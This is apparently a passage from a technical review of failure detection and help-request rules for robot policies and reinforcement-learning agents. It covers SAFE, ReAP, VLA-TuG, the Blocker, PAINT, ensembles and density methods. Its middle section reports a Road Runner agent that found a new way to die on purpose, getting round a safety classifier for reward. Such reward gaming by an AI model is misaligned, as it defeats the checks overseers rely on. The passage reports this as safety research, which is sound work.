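The system raises an alarm if either the current or predicted risk is too high. Liu and colleagues compared it with SAFE's running-total version on four combinations of policy and task set. Warning time is how far into a failed run the first alarm comes, on average, as a share of the run's length.

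| Policy and tasks | SAFE: balanced accuracy | ReAP: balanced accuracy | SAFE: warning time | ReAP: warning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 68.7% | 77.0% | 64.1% | 32.6% |
| π0, LIBERO-10 | 86.9% | 86.5% | 37.8% | 39.5% |
| π0.5, two-armed tasks | 66.8% | 78.5% | 60.5% | 30.6% |
| Fast-WAM, two-armed tasks | 55.9% | 77.9% | 71.9% | 59.2% |

ReAP did much better in three of the four settings and about the same in the fourth. A missed failure counts as a warning at 100%, so part of the difference in warning times comes from catching more failures rather than catching them sooner.

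The predictor uses the proposed action. When Liu and colleagues gave it actions from a different run of the same task, its balanced accuracy on OpenVLA fell from 76.4% to 66.5%. But the detector alone, which uses only current information, reached 74.4%. Looking ahead therefore added 2 percentage points, and most of the accuracy came from learning to recognize failure.

### Training on the steps before a failure

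*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) counts an alarm only if it comes no later than the failure, because balanced accuracy ignores timing. Like SAFE, its detector, VLA-TuG, uses a VLA's internal features, but it trains only on the part of each failed run before the failure. Podolinsky and colleagues argue that later steps teach a detector to recognize a run that has already failed, which does not help it predict failure.

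Their score is the average share of failures caught in time, over false alarm rates from 0% to 40%. A detector that raised alarms at random would score no more than 20%. The results below use SAFE's LSTM version:

| Test | VLA-TuG | SAFE |
|---|---|---|
| New runs of simulated training tasks | 67.9% | 64.6% |
| New simulated tasks | 40.2% | 40.4% |
| New simulated skills, such as pushing a button | 39.0% | 30.1% |
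| New real-robot tasks | 25.8% | 25.1% |

VLA-TuG clearly outperforms SAFE on new skills but not in the other three tests. On new LIBERO-10 tasks, which are not in the table, the result depended on the policy. VLA-TuG scored 47.9% against SAFE's 34.9% for π0.5, but 47.4% against 51.2% for another VLA, GR00T. Both detectors are much worse at warning in time when the task is new, and on the real robot they do little better than chance.

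VLA-TuG also chooses its threshold differently. The user sets a maximum false alarm rate and a minimum share of failures to catch in time. The method looks for a threshold that meets both targets with 90% confidence, and gives no threshold if it can't find one. It gave none in four to seven of 14 simulated trials, depending on the targets. When it did give a threshold, that threshold met both targets on familiar tasks in every trial. On unseen tasks, the thresholds met the false alarm target in 40% to 86% of trials, compared with at most 21% for two standard methods.

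With both limits in place, Podolinsky and colleagues can also calculate how far to trust an alarm. If a share p of runs fail, the chance that an alarm is right is at least

pβ / (pβ + (1 − p)α)

Suppose a detector flags at least 60% of the runs that fail (β = 0.6) and at most 20% of those that succeed (α = 0.2). If half of all runs fail, at least 75% of its alarms are correct. If only 5% fail, that minimum drops to about 14%. These detectors have mostly been tested where failures were common, so a supervisor of a reliable robot should expect a much larger share of the same detector's alarms to be false.

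### Do failure predictors transfer to new tasks?

All of these methods need recorded failures, unlike novelty scores and ensembles. FAIL-Detect, for example, learns from successful runs alone. The real-robot test of SAFE used 390 failed runs, which would be expensive to collect if each failure damaged something.

Runs are cheap to label. Podolinsky and colleagues had the language model Gemini annotate 3,180 runs from video, at about one cent per failed run. Developers still need the failures themselves, but they can produce many of them in simulation. Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026), in *SAFECAST*, trained a detector in simulation and used real runs only to set its threshold. It outperformed a detector trained on real runs. Developers also get failures from the tests they have to run before deploying a policy.

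A detector may learn the failures of its training tasks and miss new kinds, and this objection is harder to answer. If failures on every task fell in the same zone of each VLA's feature space, a detector could recognise failure on any task. SAFE's map of π0-FAST's features suggests such a zone, but when Liu and colleagues mapped OpenVLA's features, successes and failures were barely separated. SAFE's AUROC on unseen tasks with OpenVLA was only 0.735, so the zone may be much clearer in some policies than in others.

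Reading camera images instead of internal features doesn't solve the problem. When Liu and colleagues kept three tasks out of training, ReAP's balanced accuracy on them was 67.7%, compared with 66.1% for random network distillation and 65.3% for SAFE. Even then, the thresholds were set on successful runs of the new tasks, which wouldn't be available for a truly new instruction. ReAP does have the advantage of working across policies, since it needs only images and proposed actions. A version trained on OpenVLA's runs reached 81.8% on π0's runs, not far below the 86.5% of a version trained on π0 itself.

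Another response is to make the training runs more varied. Rajaprakash and colleagues added distracting objects to the scene and reworded the instructions, ran the policy again, and used the new runs to train SAFE's detector and set its threshold. They then tested the detector on a real robot with new objects, tasks and lighting. They report F1 averaged over a range of thresholds. F1 combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of failures caught. The extra runs raised F1 from 0.75 to 0.81 for π0-FAST and from 0.41 to 0.54 for π0, but for π0 a rule that predicted failure every time would have scored 0.73.

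## Asking before an irreversible mistake in reinforcement learning

Failure detectors such as SAFE's learn from hundreds of recorded failures, so they are little help when even one failure is too many. Reinforcement learning makes this problem worse, because the agent learns by trying actions. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) point out in *Trial without Error* that an agent with no prior knowledge and no model of its surroundings learns to avoid a catastrophic action only after trying it, or a similar action, and receiving a bad reward. A car may drive too slowly while it learns, but it must never hit a pedestrian.

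Training in simulation makes the errors harmless, but Saunders and colleagues doubt that a simulation can reproduce how people react to a machine. Starting from a policy that imitates a careful person also helps, though later reinforcement learning can lead the policy to take catastrophic actions again.

### Blocking catastrophic actions

Saunders and colleagues put a person between the agent and its environment:

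1. The agent proposes an action, and the person checks it before it takes effect.
2. If the action would be catastrophic, the person substitutes a safe one, and the agent receives a penalty.
3. The system records each proposed action and whether the person blocked it.
4. A classifier, the Blocker, learns to make the same decisions and then takes over from the person.

The Blocker faces the same trade-off as a request rule, although it doesn't ask for help. Because each miss allows a catastrophe, the Blocker's threshold can start low enough to block many harmless actions and then rise until the agent can learn the task.

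The tests used three Atari games, and the researchers defined one outcome in each as catastrophic: moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level in Road Runner. A last-moment correction could prevent any of these. Unsupervised agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. Agents overseen by a human for 4.5 hours and then by the Blocker caused none in Pong or Space Invaders. In Road Runner, deaths fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame.

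An earlier Blocker for Road Runner had failed. The agent could repeat the first level, where it scored more than on the second, by dying at the right moment. The Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found another way, waiting in the top right corner for its pursuer. The death rate rose almost to that of an unsupervised agent. The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting labels and retrained the Blocker, which cut the rate by a factor of 20. An agent that is still learning can discover, by trial and error, dangerous actions that a safety classifier fails to block, especially if they lead to more reward.

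Penalties alone didn't work either. Agents that were heavily penalized for catastrophes but not blocked from causing them kept causing them. In Pong, even after an agent had mastered the game, its probability of taking a catastrophic action swung between one in a billion and 0.3 as training continued. The attempts stopped only when the researchers turned learning off and made the agent always choose its most probable action. The agent was apparently forgetting how bad the catastrophe was and having to relearn it.

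The main obstacle is human time, which Saunders and colleagues estimate as

C = t × ρ × N

Here t is the time a person needs per observation, ρ is the number of observations for each catastrophe the agent attempts, and N is the number of attempted catastrophes the Blocker needs as examples. In Pong these were 0.8 seconds, 166 and 120, for a total of about 4.4 hours. A safer agent attempts fewer catastrophes, so a person has to watch it for longer to collect the same number of examples. After the Pong agent learned to avoid the catastrophe, ρ rose to about 100,000. If ρ had been that high from the start, collecting the 120 examples would have taken 110 days.

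Saunders and colleagues suggest letting the person rest until the agent approaches a dangerous or unfamiliar region. The rule for calling the person back would then need to catch every potential catastrophe, including new kinds. Reinforcement learning on physical robots is still mostly human-gated, according to *UniIntervene++* (2026). In its system, a second agent learns alongside the policy and decides when to step in, what to do and when to hand back control, but a human can still take over as a safety backstop.

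### Disagreement about value

Many reinforcement learning agents estimate the value of each action, which is the total future reward expected after taking it. In *Uncertainty-Aware Action Advising for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2020), da Silva and colleagues had an agent ask for advice when the variance across several estimates of an action's value was high. The method applies the idea behind ensembles to values instead of actions.

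Suppose five estimates of the value of stepping forward near a ledge are 9, 9, 8, 1 and 0. Their variance is 16.2, so the agent asks for help. On open floor the estimates are 9, 9, 8, 9 and 8, with a variance of 0.24, so it carries on. Because the disagreement is about reward, a choice between two equally good routes needn't trigger a request, whereas it might if the system compared actions. But if the agent has never fallen, all five estimates near the ledge could be about 9, and the variance would be low just before its first fall.

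### Detecting states with no way back

In *When to Ask for Help*, Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) trained agents to recognise irreversible states, from which they can't recover alone. For instance, a robot arm that has pushed its object off the table can't continue practising until someone puts the object back. Their method, PAINT, trains a classifier to estimate the probability that a state is reversible, and the agent asks for a reset when the estimate falls below 0.5.

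The supervisor doesn't have to label every state to train the classifier, because every state after an irreversible one is also irreversible. The system can ask about the middle state of a run, discard the half whose labels are now known, and repeat with the other half. In a run of 100,000 steps, about 17 answers locate the first irreversible state and so label the whole run. The supervisor gives these answers when resetting the environment, so nobody has to watch between resets.

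PAINT also teaches the agent to avoid irreversible states. An action that leads to one receives the value

(R_min − ε) / (1 − γ)

where R_min is the lowest reward available, ε is an extra penalty, and γ discounts future rewards. This is what the agent would get by receiving slightly less than the worst reward forever. Xie and colleagues prove that if the classifier's output is never wrong by more than δ, the learned policy's value falls short of the best possible by at most

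2δ(R_max − R_min + ε) / (1 − γ)²

With rewards between 0 and 1, a γ of 0.99 and a negligible ε, an agent's maximum discounted return is 100. A classifier error of 0.001 could reduce that return by up to 20, so the guarantee requires a very accurate classifier in every state.

In simulation, PAINT was useful with far less accuracy than this. It requested 80 resets while learning to move a mug around a table and 124 while learning to insert a peg, or roughly one per 25,000 steps. Earlier methods needed up to 15 times as many. In a maze with trenches, PAINT used 3,260 labels on average, while two safety methods needed 200,000, one for every step. Its classifier marked most of the maze off the route to the goal as irreversible, including places the agent could have left. These errors did no harm because the agent did not need to enter those areas to reach the goal.

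PAINT asks for help only after the agent has entered an irreversible state. This is enough if a person can pick up the mug, but not if it has broken. After asking, the agent can keep exploring at random until the reset to collect more examples of irreversible states. This helped it learn in the maze but would be reckless around anything fragile. If a new kind of irreversible state appears late in training, the classifier can also miss it, and the agent may then stay stuck for a long time without asking.

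### What a supervisor makes possible in theory

Suppose an agent has to choose between two unmarked doors. One leads to high reward forever, the other to low reward forever, and the agent can't go back through either. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls this the Heaven or Hell problem. An agent that can learn only by trying cannot guarantee a good result.

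Most theories of learning assume that the agent can recover from any error. Others judge the agent only against what a good policy could still achieve from the agent's current state. By that standard, an agent trapped in a terrible state where every action is equally bad performs perfectly.

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) lets the agent defer to a supervisor, called a mentor in this literature. The agent considers several models of the world and judges its options by the worst model that is still plausible. It acts if even that model predicts a good outcome, and otherwise defers. For example, nine plausible models might put the value of crossing a bridge at 10, while a tenth predicts a collapse and puts it at −20. The average is 7, but the pessimistic agent plans for −20 and defers.

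This approach uses Bayesian inference to track which models are plausible. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) object that the agent must start with a set of models that includes the true one, or one close to it, and that the calculations become intractable in complex environments. They use distances between states instead.

#### Asking when a state is far from earlier answers

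In their setting, the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product of its chances at each step. At 99.9% per step, an agent has only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 steps. The agent's total extra risk compared with the supervisor's, not just the average per step, should therefore fall towards zero as the number of steps T grows. The share of steps on which it asks for help should also fall towards zero.

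The key assumption is local generalization:

|μ(s, π*(s)) − μ(s, π*(s′))| ≤ L‖s − s′‖

Here μ(s, a) is the chance of avoiding catastrophe when taking action a in state s, π* is the supervisor's policy, and L is a constant. In other words, an action that the supervisor chose in a similar state is almost as safe as the one the supervisor would choose now. If L is 0.2 and the states are 0.05 apart, reusing the earlier action adds at most 0.01 to the chance of catastrophe.

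At each step, the algorithm in the 2025 paper does the following:

1. A standard learning algorithm proposes an action, based on a sample of the supervisor's earlier answers.
2. The system finds the nearest stored state in which the supervisor chose that same action.
3. If that state is more than a distance ε away, the system asks, carries out the supervisor's action and stores the answer.
4. Otherwise it carries out the proposed action. With a small fixed probability it also asks what the supervisor would have done, to keep training the learning algorithm.

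Step 2 counts only states with the same action because a different answer in a nearby state is no evidence that this action is safe. For example, if the supervisor braked in one state, that doesn't show a car can safely accelerate in a nearly identical one.

The learning algorithm asks about unfamiliar states less often over time because each answer also covers nearby states, and a finite number of answers can cover a bounded region. It still makes mistakes, but only within ε of a state where the supervisor chose the same action, so each mistake adds at most Lε to the risk. If ε shrinks faster than the number of mistakes grows, the total risk falls.

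The table shows how this works when a state is a single number and L is 1. It uses the paper's settings but leaves out constants and logarithms, so only the trend is meaningful.

| | T = 10,000 | T = 100,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Random requests | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Distance threshold ε | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Requests in unfamiliar states | 100 | 10,000 |
| Mistakes | 10 | 100 |
| Total extra risk | 0.1 | 0.01 |
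| Share of steps with a request | 11% | 1% |

Over the longer period there are ten times as many mistakes, but each adds at most a hundredth as much risk.

If a state consists of n numbers, the extra risk shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/(2n+2)), and the number of requests grows in proportion to T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). With ten numbers per state, and again ignoring constants, the share of steps with a request falls to 10% only after about 10²² steps. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the number of requests grows almost as fast as time when n is large. They expect an initial set of demonstrations to help a lot, because the agent would no longer have to cover the whole space by asking.

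#### From avoiding catastrophe to earning reward

An agent could avoid catastrophe by doing nothing useful, so the 2025 paper also gives a guarantee about reward. Its algorithm doesn't use any information about which outcomes are catastrophic, so its guarantee against catastrophe holds for every definition that satisfies local generalization. Under one such definition, a catastrophe occurs when the agent leaves the states that the supervisor would have reached. If the total extra risk of this is 0.01 and each step earns a reward of at most 1, the agent loses at worst about 1% of the available reward. Its total reward therefore approaches the supervisor's, even though some mistakes are permanent. Because the agent is only compared with its supervisor, the standard is low if the supervisor is careless or earns little reward.

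#### When similar states need different actions

Besides local generalization, the guarantee requires the supervisor's policy to come from a known class that isn't too complex. To show what can happen without this second condition, Plaut and colleagues divide a line into many short sections and choose the safe action in each at random, so the supervisor's answer in one section gives no information about the next.

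Suppose there are 10,000 sections, a million steps and 1,000 requests, with L equal to 1. At least 9,000 sections never receive an answer, so the agent must guess there, and it guesses wrong about 450,000 times. Each wrong guess adds 0.0025% to the risk on average, but together they leave the agent less than a one in 10,000 chance of survival. The supervisor knows the safe action everywhere and faces no risk. In general, an agent facing problems like this will almost certainly cause a catastrophe unless it keeps asking on a fixed share of steps.

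Local generalization fails when two similar states need different actions. Plaut and colleagues give the example of spots on an X-ray, where a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot usually carry similar risks of cancer. But if the risk jumped just above 3 mm, an agent that compared spots by size would treat the larger one as familiar and wouldn't ask. In the table, ten mistakes were tolerable because each added at most 0.01 to the risk. If any wrong action could be fatal, a single mistake might be enough to cause catastrophe. The 2024 paper proves that no algorithm can then avoid catastrophe without asking too often, even if the supervisor's policy comes from a simple class.

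Plaut and colleagues answer that a better description of the X-rays would put the two spots far apart. The agent doesn't need the description itself, only accurate distances based on it. The practical difficulty remains, because the system can't recognise an unfamiliar state without a way to determine which small differences matter. Laskey ran into the same problem with SHIV's bandwidth where the right action changed over a short distance. Plaut and colleagues describe perfect detection of unfamiliar states as a major open problem.

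### Asking for help with the wrong goal

An agent can also be competent and confident while pursuing the wrong goal. In goal misgeneralization, the agent learns a goal that matches the intended one during training but not afterwards. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether asking for help could prevent this in CoinRun, a video game in which the agent has to reach a coin.

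The coin was always at the far right of the level during training but could be anywhere in the test, where the agent tended to jump over it and keep heading right. A second agent, trained with the coin in varied places, served as the supervisor and chose the action whenever the first agent asked for help. Trinh and colleagues ran each request rule at many thresholds on 1,000 levels so they could compare the rules at equal request rates.

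Five of the rules used the agent's action probabilities. Under one of them, the agent asked for help when its most probable action had a low probability. All five improved on never asking, and none was clearly better than the others. But under these rules the agent mostly asked after it had reached the wall at the far right and found no coin there, and rarely asked when it passed the coin.

Two more rules used Deep SVDD, a neural network method related to SHIV's one-class SVM. It fits a small sphere around a summary of the training observations and treats anything far from the centre as unfamiliar. One rule used the raw image and barely beat the action-based rules, perhaps because the coin takes up so few pixels. The other used the agent's internal features and did better, though its requests for help showed no connection with the coin.

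Asking at random did about as well as the best version of Deep SVDD and significantly better than the five action-based rules. Trinh and colleagues suspect that random requests worked because they came throughout the level, so the supervisor could steer the agent before it passed the coin. Random requests had also beaten SafeDAgger's classifier in the experiments by Budnarain and colleagues.

Trinh and colleagues trained two request rules directly on the test levels to see how much better a rule could do. Both did far better than all the others, and even better than the supervisor playing alone. The rule that received the raw image asked on 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The rule that received the agent's internal features asked on 6.1% of steps with the coin and 13.4% without it. It had learned to ask near ledges, where there was often a coin.

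This suggests that the agent's features didn't represent the coin at all. Heading right had always earned the reward in training, so the agent never needed to represent the coin. A rule that uses only those features can't detect that the coin has moved.

### Comparing request rules across 19 environments

CoinRun is a single game, and the rules rank differently in other environments. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 methods in 19 simulated environments: three grid worlds, 11 video games and five robot manipulation tasks. In each, a novice policy had trained on an easier or more familiar version of the task than the one used in the test. At every step, the system decided whether the novice or an expert program should act. Each step by the expert reduced the score, and the final result was an average over a range of penalties for that help.

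The novice and expert never worked together before the test, so Danesh and colleagues had to choose thresholds without the expert. They used a deliberately weakened novice on the training tasks and had the ordinary novice act as the expert. Thresholds chosen with full access to the test conditions did little better in most environments.

No method came first in more than three of the 19 environments. Rules based on the novice's action scores significantly outperformed Deep SVDD in ten, although Deep SVDD had done better in the CoinRun study. Asking at random, with the probability tuned in advance, beat more sophisticated rules in several environments, so a new rule should at least beat well-tuned random requests.

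All of these methods left considerable room for improvement. Danesh and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train request rules with the real expert on the test tasks, which a developer usually couldn't do. This brought substantial gains in ten of the 19 environments. In a task where a robot packed pairs of objects into boxes, even the weakest trained rule scored 0.83, against 0.73 for the best ordinary rule. In the other four robot tasks, the trained rules led by at least 21% to 40%, depending on the task. As in CoinRun, they usually did better with the raw observations than with only the novice's internal features or action probabilities (in 15 of the 19 environments).

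The ordinary rules came close to the trained ones in three environments, including LavaGap, a grid world where stepping into lava is fatal. The best rules there were Deep SVDD, using the novice's features and action probabilities, and a rule that asked for help when the novice's two most probable actions were almost equally likely. Danesh and colleagues suggest that the lava produces a sharp boundary between confident and uncertain choices. But the novice had learned by trial and error on a smaller grid with lava, so it had probably died there many times. Its uncertainty at the lava's edge may come from those deaths, and an agent that had never encountered lava might walk in without asking.

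## Which measures still work in states the policy has not seen

Any measure based on a model's own confidence can fail in the same way as the agent that has never met lava. A request rule matters most in states unlike the training data, where nobody has checked the measure. Laskey therefore relies mainly on distance from the data. Supporters of ensembles reply that the members of a good ensemble do disagree in unfamiliar states, so their disagreement is still a usable warning.

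### Why models trained on old states can agree in new ones

Laskey's objection to confidence, that retraining changes which states the policy visits, also applies to committees. All the models in a committee were trained on the old states, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right in the new ones. Laskey cites a 2007 result by Burbidge, Rowland and King that query by committee can do worse than asking at random when the training and test distributions differ.

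Suppose a car reaches a junction unlike any in its training data. Three models steer 9.5, 10 and 10.5 degrees to the right, while the supervisor would steer 15 degrees to the left. The variance of the models' actions is only 0.17, so low that the junction could easily be mistaken for a familiar road, but their average action is wrong by 25 degrees. Perhaps nearly every bend with this sort of kerb went right in the demonstrations, and all three models applied that pattern to the junction.

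If the third model had steered 12 degrees left, the variance would have been 105 and the system would have asked for help, even though none of the three models would have output the right angle. An ensemble can therefore work when every member is wrong, as long as the members make different mistakes. EnsembleDAgger's pendulum test supports this reply to Laskey, since its ten networks disagreed more away from labelled states, though a pendulum's state is just two numbers.

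Novelty scores and disagreement between models both come from old data, but they behave differently in states far from that data. Novelty scores based on distance grow there whatever the models predict, while disagreement grows only if the models happen to extrapolate differently.

In an ideal ensemble, the two measures would be the same. Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026), in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, use a Gaussian process, which amounts to an infinite ensemble of smooth functions that fit the data. The variance of these functions at a new state z is

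u(z) = 1 − k(z, Z) (K + λI)⁻¹ k(Z, z)

Here k(z, Z) lists the similarity of z to each training state, using the same Gaussian bumps as a kernel density estimate. K holds the similarities between the training states, I is the identity matrix, and λ is a small constant that allows for noise. With one training state and a negligible λ, the formula reduces to 1 − k². If the bandwidth is 1, the variance is 0 at the training state, 0.63 at a distance of 1 and 0.98 at a distance of 2. The supervisor's actions don't appear in the formula, so the disagreement of this ideal ensemble depends only on where the training states lie. The practical dispute is about how closely a handful of real networks matches this ideal.

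Keller and colleagues compared this score, computed from one VLA's internal features, with the disagreement between two separately trained VLAs. They used each score to pick starting situations to hand to a stronger policy, which stood in for a human. On a scale where random choice scores 0 and perfect hindsight scores 1, two versions of the single-policy score reached 0.50 and 0.51, and the best two-policy score reached 0.48. The faster single-policy version took 0.8 minutes of computing to score 500 situations, while that two-policy score took 38.8 minutes.

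However, just counting each task's demonstrations scored 0.52. The single-policy and two-policy scores mostly identified tasks with little data, and neither helped much in choosing between situations within a task. Within tasks, after ten rounds of collecting demonstrations at random, the best single-policy score reached 0.11 and the best two-policy score 0.07. When Keller and colleagues altered the inputs, for example by rewording an instruction, one single-policy score worked better within tasks than the two-policy score did.

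### Four states that separate the measures

The table shows whether each measure would normally trigger a request for help in four kinds of state, given sensible thresholds and a failure predictor trained on recorded failures. SHIV combines the first two measures.

| State | Novelty | Past training error | Ensemble disagreement | Spread of one policy's samples | Predicted failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
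| Familiar and easy | No | No | No | No | No |
| Familiar, with inconsistent labels | No | Yes | Often not | Yes | Only if the policy fails there |
| Unseen, but the models agree | Yes | No | No | Often not | Unreliable |
| Familiar but unforgiving | No | Often not | No | Often not | Yes |

The junction belongs in the third row, where novelty is the only dependable measure, and the crowded shelf belongs in the fourth, where predicted failure is the only one. This fits ThriftyDAgger's results, which got worse when either novelty or estimated risk was removed. In the second row, a request for help may help a deployed robot but probably won't improve its training.

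### Novelty and disagreement in direct tests

Laskey compared five rules on 50 tracks in the driving simulator: confidence, a committee, MMD, a one-class SVM alone, and SHIV. He trained each rule on the supervisor's first two laps, tested it on the states in the policy's first run, and measured the share of risky states that it classified as safe. The one-class SVM missed far fewer risky states than confidence, the committee or MMD. SHIV missed the fewest, about half as many as MMD.

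MMD is also a novelty measure, and Laskey gave it the same bandwidth as the SVM. A novelty measure therefore does not necessarily beat a committee, and how novelty is measured matters a great deal.

The test also has three limits. It counted misses but not false alarms, so a rule that asked for help in every state would have scored perfectly. It covered only the first run, although the argument concerns states that change with every round. Finally, the committee was a weak comparison. Its three linear classifiers were each trained on 80% of the same data, so any two shared at least 60% of it. They also chose only between left, straight and right, which left little room for disagreement. A committee of more varied networks might have done better.

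Biré and colleagues tested novelty against stronger opponents. EnsembleDAgger used both its doubt rule and its discrepancy rule, and LazyDAgger used the true distance from the expert's action instead of a classifier's estimate. Both rules therefore had access to the expert's actions, while RND-DAgger used only the novelty of the state to decide who should act. These are averages over eight runs:

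| Method | Racing: success | Racing: switches | Maze: success | Maze: switches | HalfCheetah: reward | HalfCheetah: switches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RND-DAgger | 94.4% | 368 | 71.7% | 1,214 | 2,490 | 708 |
| EnsembleDAgger | 95.2% | 2,785 | 62.6% | 2,871 | 2,489 | 1,452 |
| LazyDAgger | 93.9% | 3,437 | 57.5% | 1,238 | 2,314 | 312 |

In the racing game, RND-DAgger was about as successful as EnsembleDAgger but switched less than a seventh as often. In the maze, it produced clearly the best policy. On HalfCheetah, it switched more than twice as often as LazyDAgger, although Biré and colleagues describe the two numbers as similar.

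On HalfCheetah, RND-DAgger switched less often than EnsembleDAgger because of its minimum expert time; without that minimum, it switched more often. Fewer switches therefore don't necessarily mean that novelty is a better measure of when to ask. The maze result is better evidence for novelty, because it concerns the quality of the policy rather than the number of switches.

All the experts in the table were programs or trained networks. Rules that compare actions work well with a network that always acts the same way, so RND-DAgger might have done better against those rules if the experts had been human. In a separate racing test with a human expert, RND-DAgger performed about as well as HG-DAgger with a similar number of demonstrations. It took much less of the expert's time, because nobody had to watch the car between requests and the game could run faster than normal.

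The ranking reverses in Lee and Har's simulated tests. Random network distillation, the novelty score, had an average AUROC of 0.736, compared with 0.866 for PFD, their measure of disagreement. The novelty score's AUROC ranged from 0.968 in one set of tasks to 0.542, barely better than guessing, in another. Lee and Har point out that a successful run can also look unlike earlier successes. The novelty score was trained on only 50 successful runs per group of tasks, which may have put it at a disadvantage.

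One of their failed runs shows that disagreement can expose a memorised habit. The robot picked up a bowl correctly but put it where the plate had stood in training, although the plate had moved. PFD's score crossed its threshold before the robot failed. The outcome in the junction example is therefore possible but not inevitable, even when the policy itself shows no hesitation.

### When every model ignores the same change

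Making an ensemble more varied helps only if its members take in the information that has changed. In *Nothing to Disagree About*, Khan and Šiljak (2026) show what can happen when they don't. They studied world models, which predict what a robot will see after an action, rather than policies. In their simulation, a robot pushes a T-shaped block, and three separately trained networks predict the next observation from the last three frames.

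When Khan and Šiljak made the floor slippery, the error in the predicted position of the block rose to 2.79 times its normal level, but disagreement between the three networks fell to 0.77 times its normal level. An alarm set to go off in 5% of normal runs went off in only 2% of the slippery ones. When they changed the lighting but not the physics, disagreement rose to 1.13 times its normal level, its largest increase under any of these changes.

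This happened because all three networks had learned to use the block's position and ignore its motion. A small classifier could recognise the slippery floor from the same frames with an AUROC of 0.77, so the frames did contain signs of it. But removing all the block's motion from the earlier frames changed the networks' error by only a few per cent. In training, the block moved only while the robot pushed it, so a single frame and the planned action were nearly enough to predict the next frame. Khan and Šiljak therefore doubt that new random starting weights would help.

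A novelty score that looks at one image would also fail to detect the slippery floor, because the floor looks the same. A score that takes several frames, as RND-DAgger does in the racing game, might detect that the block was sliding, but Khan and Šiljak didn't test this. The gap between the predicted observation and the one that followed did double. This signal arrives one step late, and it requires a model that predicts outcomes, which most policies lack.

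The three networks received only about 5% of the published model's training and were used on a single task. The published model also ignored motion, so too little training probably doesn't explain the result.

### How density models fail

Density also has problems. A kernel density estimate needs too much data to work on images, so a natural replacement is a deep generative model, which learns how likely each possible image is. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained such a model, Glow, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and then gave it photographs of house numbers.

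Glow assigned higher likelihood to the house numbers than to new photographs of animals and vehicles. The scores were 2.389 and 3.464 bits per dimension, where a lower number means a more likely image. Each image has 3,072 dimensions, so the average gap of 1.075 bits adds up to about 3,300 bits, which means a typical house number had a density roughly 2^3,300 times higher. Two other kinds of generative model made the same mistake. A rule that triggered a request for help when density was low would have treated every house number as familiar.

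A point can have high density without being typical. If 1,000 independent numbers are each drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the density is highest where every number is 0, but almost all samples lie about 32 units from that point. A later method flags images whose likelihood is unusually high as well as those whose likelihood is unusually low, but it can still fail. According to *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019), a Glow model trained on celebrity faces gave CIFAR-10 images likelihoods closer to the typical value than those of new faces, so no threshold could reliably reject the CIFAR-10 images and accept the faces.

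Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that better models won't solve this. Density measures how common an input is in the training data, but whether the input came from a different distribution also depends on what other distributions could have produced it. For example, suppose a car's normal positions across the lane follow a bell curve centred on 0, and its positions during a fault follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. Positions 1.5 and −1.5 have the same density in normal driving. But 1.5 is 2.7 times as likely during a fault as in normal driving, while −1.5 is only about 1/150 as likely, and nobody can work out this difference from the normal positions alone.

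Distances between a network's internal features are no safer, because nothing in training makes a network learn features that its task doesn't require. Li, Lu and colleagues trained a classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then used feature distances to detect dogs. The AUROC was 0.537, because the features of dogs and cats overlapped heavily. The CoinRun agent, whose features apparently didn't represent the coin, had the same problem. Irrelevant features also make the distances less reliable, a problem similar to that of the robot that keeps asking for help in front of a television. With larger classifiers, keeping only the most useful directions in feature space raised AUROC by more than 10 points on average, but the useful directions were different for each kind of unfamiliar image.

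Li, Lu and colleagues make a similar argument against ensembles. More training data reduces epistemic uncertainty, but unfamiliar inputs still exist. In their experiment, detection of these inputs got worse as the training set grew. However, the ensemble members differed only in their last, linear layer, which enough data can determine completely. Larger networks that fit the same data may still differ on other inputs, so the argument is weaker against full ensembles than against this simplified one.

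Even perfect detection of unfamiliar states would not be enough to decide when to ask for help, because the policy may handle many of those states well. For example, a household robot that asked for help whenever it saw a new towel would soon annoy its owner with unnecessary requests.

### Several correct actions

The spread of a policy's sampled actions has the opposite weakness, since a well-trained policy that can pass an obstacle on either side will sample both routes. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, replace variance with entropy, which depends on how many different actions are plausible rather than how far apart they are. They divide the range of actions into bins and compute

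H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of samples in bin i. The table compares the two measures for steering angles, with bins 2 degrees wide and logarithms to base 2.

| Sampled angles | Variance | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| All 10° right | 0 | 0 bits |
| Half 10° left, half 10° right | 100 | 1 bit |
| Spread evenly from 10° left to 10° right | 33 | 3.3 bits |

Variance is highest for the policy with two clear plans, while entropy is highest for the policy with no clear plan, which is more likely to need help. The full score, action-chunk entropy, is the sum of the entropies of all the steps in the planned movement. It relies on correct actions forming a few separate groups. If a robot could stack three blocks in any of six orders, six equally good plans might give an entropy of 2.6 bits, well above the entropy for two plans.

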